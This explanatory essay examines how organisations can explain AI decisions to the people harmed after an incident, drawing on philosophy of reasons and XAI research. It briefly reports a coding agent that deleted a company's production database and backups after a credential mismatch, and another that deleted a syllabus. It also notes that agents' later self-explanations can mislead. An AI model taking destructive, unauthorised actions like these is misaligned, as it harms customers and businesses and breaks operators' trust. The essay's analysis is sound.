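# Explaining an AI system's decision to the people it affected after an incident

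## Three questions people ask when an AI system has harmed them

Explaining an AI system's decision after an incident means telling the people affected why it happened. Most of those who ask are not engineers. They include a claimant whose benefit payment stopped after a computer flagged the claim, a pedestrian whom a self-driving car hit, and the customer of a small firm whose records an AI agent deleted. They all ask "why?", but that can mean several different questions, and an organisation can answer one truthfully without answering the others.

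### What counts as an incident, and who is in it

An incident is an event in which a deployed AI system caused or contributed to harm, or made a decision that turned out to be wrong. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines the term more narrowly, requiring actual harm, direct or indirect, to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard" rather than an incident. The wider definition also includes wrong decisions because a person who lost a payment by mistake wants an explanation whether or not the loss fits one of the OECD's categories.

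An affected person is someone who bears the outcome, usually without technical training or access to the system. The operator is the organisation that used the system and made or carried out the decision, such as the benefits agency or the company running the self-driving cars. The developer is the organisation that built the system or the model inside it. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) calls this report's operator a "deployer" and the developer a "provider", and uses "operator" as an umbrella term for both, plus importers, distributors and others.

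These roles can overlap. PocketOS is a small American company that sells booking software to car rental firms. In April 2026, an AI coding agent it was using ran into mismatched login credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting a storage volume. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the company's live database and the backups on that volume were gone in about nine seconds. According to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, the agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the storage belonged to the cloud supplier Railway. Railway later recovered the data, but TechRound reported that in the meantime renters were arriving to collect cars and staff could not match them with bookings.

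PocketOS was the operator and was also harmed, so the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of such events, counts harm to both the company and its customers. The renter at the counter was two steps further removed from the agent than PocketOS and had probably never heard of any of the firms involved.

### What the affected person wants to know

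Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), which develops methods for explaining what AI systems do, have long accepted that different people need different explanations. One common classification, which *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) takes from Langer and colleagues, divides people into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators.

Engineers want to find the fault and fix it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes developers using explanations to debug a model, choose its inputs and improve its training data. The operator's managers need to keep the system running and defend its outputs to customers. Regulators and auditors want rigorous documents that demonstrate compliance. These needs conflict. An explanation detailed enough for a developer may overwhelm a layperson, and a simplified version may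 not satisfy a regulator.

There is less evidence about affected people. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) argue in *Information That Matters* that existing explanations rarely meet their needs. They interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, including job-seekers, retired people, personnel counsellors and care workers. Each participant heard about either an algorithm that predicts a job-seeker's chances of employment or a health wristband for elderly care, and could ask anything before deciding whether the system should be adopted. Participants asked 18 questions about the intention behind the system, four about who was responsible for it and nine about whether it was right to use it. They asked 187 questions about how the system worked technically, but many of those came only after the researchers had given them a list of questions that drew on the needs of expert users.

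Participants who saw high risks wanted to know the intentions behind a system, while those who saw low risks asked how it operated. All of them were judging a proposal, not an incident that had already happened. Someone a system has already harmed has good reason to see the risk as high, so questions about intention and responsibility presumably matter even more after an incident, though the interviews did not test this.

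Schmude and colleagues sort such questions using the example of an alarm clock. It buzzes because a circuit closed, because its makers built it to wake people at a set time, and because its owner wants enough time before work. All three explanations are true, but only the last is about what a person wants. Many of the questions affected people ask about an AI system are of this last kind, and whoever bought the system and decided what to use it for has the answers.

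### A nurse gives the wrong dose

The three answers are easiest to tell apart in a case that doesn't involve a computer. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose of a drug, and the patient's daughter asks why.

One answer is that the label had a misprint. This is a mechanism explanation, which identifies what caused the outcome, whether inside the person or system that acted or in their surroundings. A fuller version would trace how the misprint arose and how it got past the pharmacy's checks.

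Another answer is that the nurse thought the figure on the label was the prescribed dose. This is a reason explanation, which gives a person's motivating reason, meaning what she thought counted in favour of her action.

The daughter may also be asking what made it acceptable to give her mother that much. A justification is an argument that the decision was acceptable, and it has to rest on normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of an act whatever the person acting thought. Nothing justified this dose, because the prescription was for a tenth of the amount and no fact about the patient favoured more.

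So a reason explanation can be entirely true while the act it explains remains unjustified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him, falsely, that she is unfaithful. An accurate report of what moved Othello does not justify the murder. The entry also distinguishes Othello's *belief*, which explains the killing, from what he thinks favours it, which is Desdemona's supposed infidelity. The same distinction applies to the nurse. Her motivating reason was that this was the prescribed dose, which was false. It is true that she believed it, and her belief helps explain what she did.

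Hearing that the nurse thought it was the right dose may change how the daughter feels about the nurse. But a hospital that explains only this has left out the label, the part for which it is most plainly responsible.

There can also be a good reason for a decision that isn't the reason it was made. Suppose, to use the encyclopedia's example, that a tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity, but a government introduces it because several ministers hold shares in a maker of low-sugar drinks. Similarly, after an incident, an operator can construct a respectable argument for a decision when nothing in that argument played any part in producing it.

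People use the word "reason" for every kind of answer to these questions. Fogal, in *Deflationary Pluralism about Motivating Reasons*, argues that all reasons answer why-questions, but different kinds answer different ones. Jim's quitting his job is a reason why he is broke. Rachel's reason for going into law is that it pays well. Rain is a reason to stay inside, even for someone who goes out anyway. Logins (2022), in *The Explanation View*, says the difference lies in what needs explaining. "I was hungry" explains why someone ate chips. If Karl's grandmother is ill and has not heard from him for a while, that explains why he *ought* to call her, whether or not he does.

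The misprint does give the nurse an excuse. In the 1950s, the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished excuses from justifications. Someone who justifies an act argues that it was right, while someone who excuses it admits that it was wrong but denies some or all of the blame. A host who unknowingly serves guests a poisoned cake has an excuse if the ignorance was not the host's fault.

Some philosophers would put this differently. Perspectivists hold that what a person has reason to do depends partly on what she knows, so the host may have been justified in serving the cake, and the nurse in giving the dose. Objectivists reply that only the facts can make an act right, and that ignorance affects only blame. The objectivist usage is better suited to explanations after an incident because it makes the speaker state separately that the outcome was wrong and how far anyone is to blame for it. A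 perspectivist can accept the substance of both statements and will disagree only with the wording.

Writers on AI also use "justification" loosely. In *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which draws on legal scholarship, a justification sets out why a decision is right and just, which is close to the sense used here. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a narrower use, in which a justification gives reasons to believe that a prediction is correct. A decision based on a correct prediction can still be unacceptable. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018), any explanation that concerns a specific decision has the scope of a "justification", even if it gives no grounds for thinking the decision was good.

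Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can have motivating reasons at all. The questions about mechanism and justification arise in either case.

### The systems, and why they are hard to read

A scoring model takes recorded facts about a person, such as income or past claims, and returns a number, such as the estimated likelihood that a claim is fraudulent. A classifier returns a category instead. For example, a classifier in a car sorts what the cameras pick up into pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. Developers train these models on many past cases, using a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the known answers, rather than writing the rules by hand.

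Martens and colleagues point out that an AI system usually combines its models with further decision logic, business rules and blacklists. Somebody also chose the score above which a claim goes on hold. A mechanism explanation that covers only the model may therefore miss the rule or threshold that stopped the payment. Martens and colleagues also separate "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The first question is about the model and the rules around it, while the second is about the applicant's actual finances, which the model may track only through rough proxies.

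Developers train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, and it writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Many language models now write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Testing is needed to establish how accurately this text shows how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like a record of that process.

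An agent is a language model that developers have connected to software tools. Other programs run some of the text it writes as commands and return the results as more text. This repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. This is how a model that only writes text was able to delete a database at PocketOS. When the company's founder asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote, among other things, "I guessed instead of verifying". Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes another case, in which the agent blamed the loss on "my own carelessness". Both replies sound like a person admitting fault, but neither identifies which permissions or commands made the deletion possible.

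People call such models black boxes, though their contents aren't necessarily hidden. Sheh and Monteath observe that one can print out every weight (a number learned in training) and every intermediate value in a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI. The printout would be a complete record of the computation, but no human could make sense of it for anything but the most trivial problem. By contrast, a reader can follow the path from the facts of a case to the result in a small decision tree, a model made of explicit yes-or-no rules.

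The usual remedy is a post hoc explanation, computed after the decision by a separate method. Typically a second algorithm analyzes how the first responds to its inputs and reports which inputs seemed to matter, or what change would have reversed the decision. Martens and colleagues find some irony in adding a second complex system to explain an opaque one. The explanation can also be wrong. In one of their examples, a lender's explanation cites "employment stability", which the model does not use.

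Sheh and Monteath point out that many explanations can fit a decision, but only one matches the process that produced it, and the person reading an explanation may be unable to tell whether it is the true one. They think this is sometimes harmless. If a service robot surprises its user, for example, a plausible explanation that the user readily accepts may serve better than the true one. But they require the true explanation for forensic work. A person asking about an incident that affected her needs it too, even if the letter she receives is written like a customer service reply.

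### The steps, in order

1. Work out what the person is asking. "Why did you stop my money?" may be a request for the cause, a question about what the system was acting on, or a complaint that the decision was wrong.
2. Set the standard that the answer has to meet. Part of it is moral and part is legal, since some laws give affected people a right to be told.
3. Find out what happened, from records and where possible by replay, which means running the system again on the recorded situation, unchanged or with one factor altered. An operator that drafts its letter before this step is guessing.
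4. Produce the explanation with a method that suits the system. What works for a fraud score will not work for an agent that ran a string of commands.
5. Write it for a reader who has no technical training and who may be angry, frightened or out of money.
6. Judge the result on two counts: whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually influenced the decision, and whether the person who asked can understand it.

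## Whether an AI system has reasons to give

Suppose a benefits agency's fraud model puts a claim on hold, and the agency's engineers find that a recent change of address raised the claim's score. The agency could tell the claimant, "Your change of address raised your score." It could also say, "The system held your payment because it took your change of address to be suspicious." The second explanation, which many people would find easier to follow, credits the system with a motivating reason, something the system itself took to count in favour of holding the money. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have such reasons.

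If AI systems have motivating reasons, the agency can explain a model's decision much as it would explain a caseworker's. If they don't, the second sentence is false even if the engineers did their work well, and the claimant may draw conclusions from it that the agency never intended.

### Predicting a machine as if it had beliefs

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends explanations that cite beliefs and aims. People already explain official decisions this way, for example by saying that a judge gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him. Zerilli argues that the same kind of explanation will often be enough for someone to assess whether an automated decision was justified.

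The argument borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, which is possible in principle for everything but rarely practical. The design stance uses what the parts are for, as when someone predicts how a chainsaw will behave from a diagram of its moving parts. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and asks what such an agent ought to do, given its beliefs and desires. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Someone who assumes that it wants to win and knows the rules and the position can predict its moves far more easily than someone working from its circuits. On the core version of Dennett's account, anything people can usefully predict in this way is by definition an intentional system, and there is no deeper fact about whether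 it is one.

Zerilli sets two conditions. The explanation must have a belief-and-desire structure, or something close to it, and it must let people track the system's behaviour. Roughly, someone who knows the explanation should be able to predict outputs from inputs much better than chance, and about as well as people's own stated reasons predict what they will do. The explanation need not be complete or follow the calculation the model actually performed.

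That last concession is a serious one for anyone investigating an incident. Suppose a fraud model flags every claim from one district and no others. Of 200 claimants, 100 live in the district, and 80 of those are under 25. Only 20 of the 100 who live elsewhere are under 25. Someone could falsely explain that the system flags young claimants because it takes youth to be a sign of fraud. This explanation would correctly predict the decisions for the 80 young claimants in the district and the 80 older claimants outside it. That is 160 decisions out of 200, or 80%, where guessing would get about half, even though age played no part in any of them.

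Changing one fact at a time exposes the error. If somebody raises a flagged claimant's recorded age from 22 to 45 and leaves the address alone, the explanation predicts that the flag will disappear, which it never does. Zerilli could fairly reply that tracking a system's behaviour includes tracking it on altered cases like this one, and that addition makes the test much better. But an explanation that passes such tests is worth giving because it is faithful, and the belief-and-desire wording adds nothing to the evidence. Without such tests, a claimant may hear that her age counted against her and spend her appeal contesting the wrong thing.

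### How well people know their own reasons

Zerilli compares AI systems with people, which may not be a high standard for explanation. Several philosophers have argued that human decisions are as opaque as a neural network's, so it is unfair to demand more of the machine. Zerilli puts people in the same class as image-recognition networks, as systems that could in principle be described completely, though no expert could follow the description.

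The usual evidence comes from experiments on choice blindness. Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs, showed them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most participants did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Some argue from this that a doctor's account of a decision may have as little to do with its causes as explanation software's account of a model's output.

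In later experiments, when participants saw the same faces again, they kept choosing the one they had defended, not the one they had originally picked. In another study, people rated a policy statement, and the researchers then told some of them that they had endorsed the opposite claim. Many believed this and argued for the opposite claim. Their change of attitude lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons.

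Philosophers who study "mindshaping" take such results as a sign that stating a reason is partly a commitment. A manager who says she turned down an applicant for lack of experience has told her colleagues how she will treat the next applicant without experience. If she then hires one, they will call her inconsistent rather than conclude that inexperience is only sometimes her reason. People want to avoid such criticism, so they tend to make their later decisions match what they have said. An explanation that was inaccurate when they gave it can therefore become a good guide to what they do next.

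Explanation software does not change the model it describes. A post hoc method may report that a model relied on age, but the model carries on as before, whether or not the report was right. Engineers could in theory force the model to follow the explanation, but then they would no longer need the model, because the explanation would already contain the rule. So a false explanation stays false until a person notices and fixes it. People who hear the explanation presented as the system's reasons will tend to assume, wrongly, that such errors correct themselves.

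The strength of this objection depends on what the affected person is asking. Mindshaping makes people more predictable in future, but it can't change why the manager rejected the last applicant, and a person harmed in an incident is asking about the past. On that question, the choice-blindness results should also worry anyone who relies on a caseworker's recollection. But the participants were judging faces and policies with little at stake, and the experimenters did not collect their reasons before the swap. The results show that people can defend a choice they didn't make, but they don't establish how often officials misreport the reasons for their actual decisions.

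The objection is stronger when it concerns promises, which an agency can make and the model can't. An agency that writes "we treat a recent change of address as grounds for a check" can hold itself to that in later cases, and people can complain if it doesn't.

Lawyers also argue over comparisons between the opacity of AI systems and that of human decision-makers. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* discusses "universal inscrutability" arguments, which appeal to human opacity, and an objection by Sarid and Ben-Zvi that the biochemistry of an official's brain is irrelevant to justifying an administrative decision. The reply is that defenders of these arguments also think that explaining a legal decision means giving its normative grounds, and that a causal diagram of the brain would not help. If so, the inability to trace an official's neurons has never excused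 the official from giving grounds, and an agency that uses a model has a poor excuse for not giving them if it appeals to the model's opacity.

### Someone to hold responsible

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) also recommend explaining AI systems by reasons, but they start from the need for somebody to blame. In their running example, Herbert, a human resources manager, must fill an important management post, and April, a Black woman, applies for it.

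In the first version, Herbert rejects April because of her race and gender. He is of sound mind, so it is appropriate to blame him and take legal action. In the second, the company uses an automated system to screen applicants, and it ranks April last and drops her. Her low rank may be due to her race or to a proxy for it, such as her postcode, university or hobbies. April has suffered much the same wrong, but there may be no person who excluded her. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of situation a responsibility gap.

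Baum and colleagues argue that April may not be able to blame the developer, because the discrimination might have been impossible for anyone to foresee. And if only the developer has to answer for it, the companies that use the product have little reason to be careful. They want a person who is directly responsible for the decision, partly because the prospect of blame makes people diligent and partly as a matter of justice.

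So they put Herbert back in charge of the decisions, and the system now only makes recommendations. But people are responsible for what they do only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. If Herbert follows an unexplained ranking, he may be responsible for rejecting April's application without being responsible for discriminating against her. He therefore needs an explanation of the recommendation before he acts on it.

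Baum and colleagues argue that this should be an explanation by reasons, using cases in which Herbert and the system disagree. Each may have information that the other lacks. Suppose the system ranks April low because of a two-year gap in her employment, and Herbert knows from her references that she spent those years running a family business. If he sees only the ranking, he can't tell whether what he knows is relevant to it. Once he learns that the gap lowered her ranking, he can see that it shouldn't count against her and overrule the system.

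This is a good argument for telling Herbert about April's employment gap, but it is less clear that he has to think of the gap as the system's own reason. He needs a fact that he can assess as a reason, for or against, and weigh against what he knows. A plain causal report can supply one, such as "The employment gap lowered her score by 12 points." The report also has to be faithful. If race lowered her score and the explanation mentions only the employment gap, Herbert may reject April with a clear conscience, and the responsibility gap returns, hidden by a reason that seems acceptable.

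April needs her explanation after the decision, not before it as Herbert does. She will want to know what the system recommended and on what basis, but also why Herbert followed the recommendation. Herbert's reasons are motivating reasons in the ordinary sense, and nobody disputes that he has them.

### Why talk of reasons may not fit a classifier

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) responds to Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues. Philosophers have two main kinds of account of reason explanations, and Graff argues that black-box models fit neither.

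On the causal or dispositional view, someone acts for a reason when certain of their states cause the action or dispose them towards it. These states must include a normative attitude, which is a view that one thing counts in favour of another. Othello's belief that Desdemona was unfaithful helps explain why he killed her, but he acted for a reason only because he took her supposed infidelity to count in favour of killing her.

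A fraud model has states that cause its outputs. A change of address alters some numbers, those numbers alter others, and the score goes up. It is hard to find anything in this sequence that amounts to taking the change of address as a reason for a hold, beyond making a hold more likely. Graff thinks it is unclear how the states of a black-box model could ever ground such an attitude.

On the interpretative view, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the perspective of whoever made it. Anyone who offers one must therefore be able to answer further questions of the same kind accurately. If a caseworker is asked why she found a change of address suspicious, she may say that she has seen people claim from two addresses at once. If she is asked why that bothers her, she may say that the money should go to people who need it. Her answers make sense because she has beliefs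 and concerns that other people recognise. The same questions about the model have few true answers. Claims with a recent change of address were more often fraudulent in its training data, but the concern about public money is the agency's rather than the model's.

Graff concludes that causal explanations suit these systems better, and that talk of reasons risks creating false expectations and over-reliance. A defender of Zerilli could reply that Graff's standard is too demanding, because on Dennett's account a system has beliefs if attributing them to it successfully predicts its behavior. But by that looser standard, "the system took your change of address to be suspicious" means only that one can predict the system's outputs by treating it as an agent with suspicions, and claimants won't read the sentence that way.

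Even the word "causal" is open to dispute. Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that machine learning systems are best thought of as mathematical objects, so explaining an output is more like explaining why a sum comes out as it does than finding what caused a fire. That is a fair point about the model as a function, but in an incident a particular computer ran that function on a particular person's data and a payment stopped. The explanation "with your old address the score would have been 61 instead of 78, and we hold claims above 70" is true on either view.

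Investigators can also look inside the model without mentioning reasons. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) applies to neural networks the method biologists and neuroscientists use to explain organisms. They break the system into parts, find out what each part does, and show how the organisation of the parts produces the behaviour. Single units rarely make good parts, so researchers look for larger patterns and circuits.

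### Two attempts to find reasons inside the machine

Three of the four philosophers behind the case of Herbert and April have since defended the stronger claim that AI systems have reasons of their own. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its practical reasons (its reasons for acting). They start from the premise that people use AI systems because the systems work so well for them. According to the summary in Utrecht University's *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026), Schmidt added in a March 2026 presentation of the argument that such explanations can faithfully describe what drives the outputs, rather than being convenient fictions.

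Good performance across many cases does not by itself show that an AI system has reasons for its outputs. The argument that it does is that such a system must be sensitive to whatever makes its outputs good. A model that keeps picking out the patients who need intensive care must respond somehow to the features that count in favour of intensive care. If it gives its outputs because those features are relevant, they can reasonably be called its reasons. But the argument assumes this "because" without establishing it. Training selected a model whose outputs track the relevant features, and a model can do that without treating them as relevant, just as a smoke alarm reliably detects smoke without treating it as a reason to sound.

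The premise also gives the least support after an incident, when an explanation is most needed. The system has just failed, so its general success is weak evidence about what it was responding to that day. People also fail when acting for reasons, as the nurse with the misprinted label did, but the case for saying she had a reason didn't depend on her record of success.

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025), Hornischer and Leitgeb treat each neuron in a network as an epistemic reason, which is something that counts in favour of believing a proposition, as black clouds count in favour of believing it will rain. A neuron is a unit that holds a single number for any given input. Their method calculates how strongly each neuron supports a proposition.

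The calculation needs a set of sample situations, such as labelled images. The researchers record the neuron's number, its activation, for every sample, and this list is the neuron's "reasons vector". They also assign each sample a starting probability. Then they multiply the probability of each sample by *e* raised to the power of the neuron's activation there, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. The strength with which the neuron supports a proposition is:

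strength = ½ × ln(odds of the proposition afterwards ÷ odds beforehand)

Suppose there are four equally likely images, two of which show a 3. A neuron has activations of 2 and 1 on the threes, and 0 and −1 on the other two. Before the activations are taken into account, the odds that an image shows a 3 are even. Afterwards, the threes have weights of about 7.39 and 2.72, and the others have weights of 1 and about 0.37, so the odds are about 7.39 to 1. The natural logarithm of 7.39 is 2, so the neuron supports "this is a 3" with a strength of 1. It raises the probability of a 3 from 50% to about 88%.

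Hornischer and Leitgeb tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits, using 1,024 test images to check whether the strengths matched what the network did. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit and pushed their activations the opposite way. For every digit except 1, this changed the network's answer every time. It was harder to make the network read images of other digits as a chosen digit. Pushing the 20 neurons most in favour of the chosen digit worked about 60% of the time, except with 3, 4 and 9.

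These interventions show that the method does more than impose a story on the network. But the reasons it finds are evidence, in the way that clouds are a reason to expect rain, rather than motives. If a neuron supports "this claim is fraudulent" with a strength of 2, an investigator learns what the neuron's activity is evidence for, but not whether the system took anything to count in favour of stopping the money. Graff's objection therefore still stands.

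### Agents that write out their plans

Graff made that objection about models that classify, which return only a label. An agent like the one at PocketOS often writes a plan before it issues a command. Suppose it writes, "The credentials don't match, so I should delete the volume and create a new one." That sentence presents a fact as counting in favour of an action, which the fraud model did not do. The sentence may also be a cause of the command, since the model produces each command from the text so far, including its own plan.

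On the causal view, the objection is weaker if the sentence about credentials made a difference to what the agent did. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, states the general requirement that an agent has control over its actions only if its intentional states, such as beliefs and desires, are the difference-making causes of them. With a language model, investigators can test something close to this by replaying the recorded situation with the sentence removed. If the agent deletes the volume just as often, the sentence made no difference to the deletion.

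List also tightens Dennett's standard, which many people find makes agency depend too much on the observer. List asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent that chooses between alternatives. A program that pursues a task through a series of commands, and changes course when one fails, is a better candidate for agency than a fraud score. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, holding that current language models arguably already show some responsiveness to reasons, which it says requires neither superior intelligence nor perfect rationality.

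The interpretative view is harder to satisfy. A language model will keep answering follow-up questions, but Graff requires the answers to be accurate. According to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that would, if true, make sense of the answer, rather than a trace of the machinery. The model produces such reasons by further prediction, and human thought seems to have the same structure. That may be a fair account of ordinary conversation, but it is too low a standard after an incident. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that simply asking a model to explain its decisions can produce misleading answers.

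An agent also needs recognisable concerns. Its task supplies one, which is enough to answer the first follow-up question, since the agent deleted the volume to clear an error. But if a customer asks why clearing the error was worth risking everyone's bookings, the record may contain nothing relevant.

In *Decision-makers without Reasons*, a doctoral thesis from March 2026, Graff denies that AI systems, including agents, have motivating reasons. He argues separately that present and foreseeable systems have no moral reasons because they do not share our "form of life", a phrase from Wittgenstein. Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff* explains more simply that humans can make moral choices because they belong to a community whose members learn from each other and hold each other responsible. This is a strong argument against writing that an agent weighed the customers' interests and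 judged the deletion acceptable. It bears less on whether a mismatch in credentials moved the agent to delete something, because that takes no moral understanding.

If an agent makes a commitment such as "I will check before deleting anything", the sentence stays in the text from which it produces its next commands, so it may influence the rest of that session. A new session starts without that sentence unless somebody has saved it, so an agent's apology to one customer does not assure the next customer that it will avoid the same mistake.

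A different design could make some of these questions easier to answer. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) criticises most current agents for combining pursuing goals and following norms in a single opaque policy, and proposes an approach based on normative reasons. If an agent had to consult an explicit set of these reasons before acting, and its logs showed which ones had permitted a deletion, investigators could cite them without trusting the agent's written explanation.

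### Which wording to use

An explanation should claim only what someone has checked. For a scoring model or classifier, it should report what changed the output and avoid verbs such as "thought", "believed" and "took". For an agent, it may quote a plan the agent wrote before acting, as long as the reader can see that it is a quotation. It should say that the agent acted "because" of the plan only if someone has tested that link. The examples below, including their numbers, are invented.

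| What produced the outcome | Warranted | Not warranted |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that people wrote | "We hold any claim with a change of address in the past 30 days. We adopted this rule to catch duplicate claims." | "The system was suspicious of your move." |
| A scoring model or classifier | "Your change of address raised your score from 61 to 78. We hold claims above 70." | "The system thought you were committing fraud." |
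| An agent with a written plan that nobody has tested | "Before it deleted the data, the agent wrote that the credentials did not match." | "It deleted the data because the credentials did not match." |
| An agent with a written plan that investigators have tested | "The agent's plan gave the mismatch as grounds for deleting. With that line it deleted the data in 18 of 20 replays, and without it in 1 of 20." | "It believed that deleting your data was the right thing to do." |
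| An agent that someone questioned afterwards | "When we asked the agent why, it produced this text. We have not relied on it." | "The agent has admitted that it guessed." |
| A person who followed a recommendation | "Our reviewer accepted the system's ranking because she saw a gap in your employment." | "The system rejected you." |

Even the tested agent has a motivating reason only in a thin sense, and Graff would still dispute that. The sentence in the table doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because it describes the plan and the replays and makes no claim about the agent's mind.

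An affected person will hear more than the thinner sense of "reason". Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) base their account of AI explanations on the everyday concepts people use to understand human behaviour. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, expect people to judge a system in normative terms once it appears to act for a reason. *Noosemia* (2025) adds that a system with meaningful output and hidden workings can itself encourage people to feel attached to it and to see it as an agent.

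Suppose a system holds a claimant's payment because of a change of address, having applied the same calculation to her as to everyone else. If she is told "The system held your payment because it thought your change of address was suspicious," she will probably think that it looked at her case and formed an opinion of her, and she may feel that it has accused her of cheating. She may also think that it could have given her the benefit of the doubt. *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (2025) suggests that current AI systems plausibly lack this two-way power, to do a thing or to refrain, and are in that respect more like a fragile glass that breaks whenever something strikes it.

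If she writes back that she moved because her landlord sold the flat, she will expect the system to understand and treat her differently next month. It won't unless somebody changes her data, the model or the threshold. She will also complain about the computer's judgement, although the agency decided to stop payments at a score of 70 before anyone had looked at the claim.

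## What makes a justification good enough for the person harmed

Suppose the agency replies to the claimant whose payment stopped after she moved house. It could say that its system is highly accurate, that the change of address raised her score, that it holds claims scoring above 70 to protect public money, or that it is sorry. All four statements could be true, and she could still reasonably feel that nobody has answered her. What would count as an answer depends on what people need explanations for.

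### What people can do with an explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy". People need to have some say in the rules they live under, plan around those rules, and get mistakes and unfair treatment put right. They can do none of this without knowing the rules. In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a model that scored teachers and used the scores to help decide whom to fire. The teachers could find nobody to explain the results. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

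An interest grounds a right to explanation only if it is weighty and under threat, and if explanations would protect it better than the alternatives and impose no burden that anyone could reasonably reject. Vredenburgh thinks the interest is weighty wherever people can't avoid an institution that has power over them, such as a welfare system.

One alternative is to give people evidence of unfairness instead of an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him after a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, used that to file a discrimination complaint. Most people without a lawyer in the family would not have known they had grounds to complain. They would have needed to hear why the employers thought the test measured something relevant, which is a good argument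 for telling people the reasons for a rule as well as the rule.

Vredenburgh concludes that institutions owe people a general description of the rules, the main reasons for them, and free expert help, but not usually an account of the decision-maker's actual reasons in a particular case. An Australian welfare scheme calculated debts as if people earned the same amount every fortnight, which produced false debts for seasonal workers. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without a separate explanation of their own case.

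That worked because the rule itself was at fault. If a clerk typed the wrong date, or the system merged two people's records, a claimant could read every rule the agency has and still not know why her money stopped. Vredenburgh's main objection to personal explanations is that giving one to everyone would cost too much. After an incident, though, the operator owes them only to the people it has wronged, who should be far fewer.

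### How much detail an explanation needs

According to Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, a useful explanation should identify a difference-maker, a factor without which the decision would have gone differently. The level of detail should suit the person's purpose.

Suppose a lender refuses a mortgage and says that the applicant's lack of a long-term loan history made the difference. That explanation is enough for an applicant who wants to do better next time, but not for one who wants to know whether the refusal was fair. The lender may care about loan history because it shows how responsibly people use credit, or only because people with a long history tend to be well off. The second reason is arguably less fair and could entrench inequality, so this applicant needs to know why the lender considers loan history at all.

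Taylor doubts that opaque systems can meet this standard. Investigators may be unable to find the difference-makers in a complex model, and the system may no more have reasons of its own than a cloud has reasons for raining. Requiring explanations this good would also subject institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced, so a right to them would need a very strong justification. Taylor therefore suggests judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is sufficient grounds for objecting to it, regardless of how it works internally.

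Taylor admits that nobody has yet worked out how information about outcomes would protect fairness or autonomy. The gap is especially large for someone an incident has already harmed. Outcome figures might show that the agency stops too many payments in one district, which would help a campaigner. But a claimant there couldn't learn from them whether stopping her own payment was a mistake, or how to prevent it from happening again next month.

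Taylor's doubts also apply more to the model than to the agency, which had reasons outside the model for setting its threshold at 70. Taylor answers that organisations usually keep such reasons secret too, but that is a choice, and Taylor accepts that people can reasonably ask for reasons once an organisation becomes more open. Difference-makers can be tested for by changing one recorded fact about one claimant and running the model again, which is much easier than describing everything the model does.

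### Whose standards count

Even a detailed explanation may not satisfy the person who receives it. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) defines accountability as an obligation to justify one's conduct to someone, with a possible sanction if that person finds the justification inadequate. But people can disagree about what is adequate. A bank might defend refusing a loan by citing the past success of its methods, the science behind a psychometric test or, in Binns's more fanciful example, divine providence. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but if the applicant's always do, one person with unusual views could reject even an accurate and responsible system.

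Binns's solution is public reason, the idea that rules must be justifiable on grounds all reasonable people could accept, without appeal to controversial doctrines. This standard applies to complaints as well as decisions. A landlord can't justify turning tenants away because of their religion, and a tenant who benefited from that discrimination has no good complaint when a fairer system ends it. Binns also thinks we may decide that a justification fails by default if the operator can say only that a neural network produced the decision.

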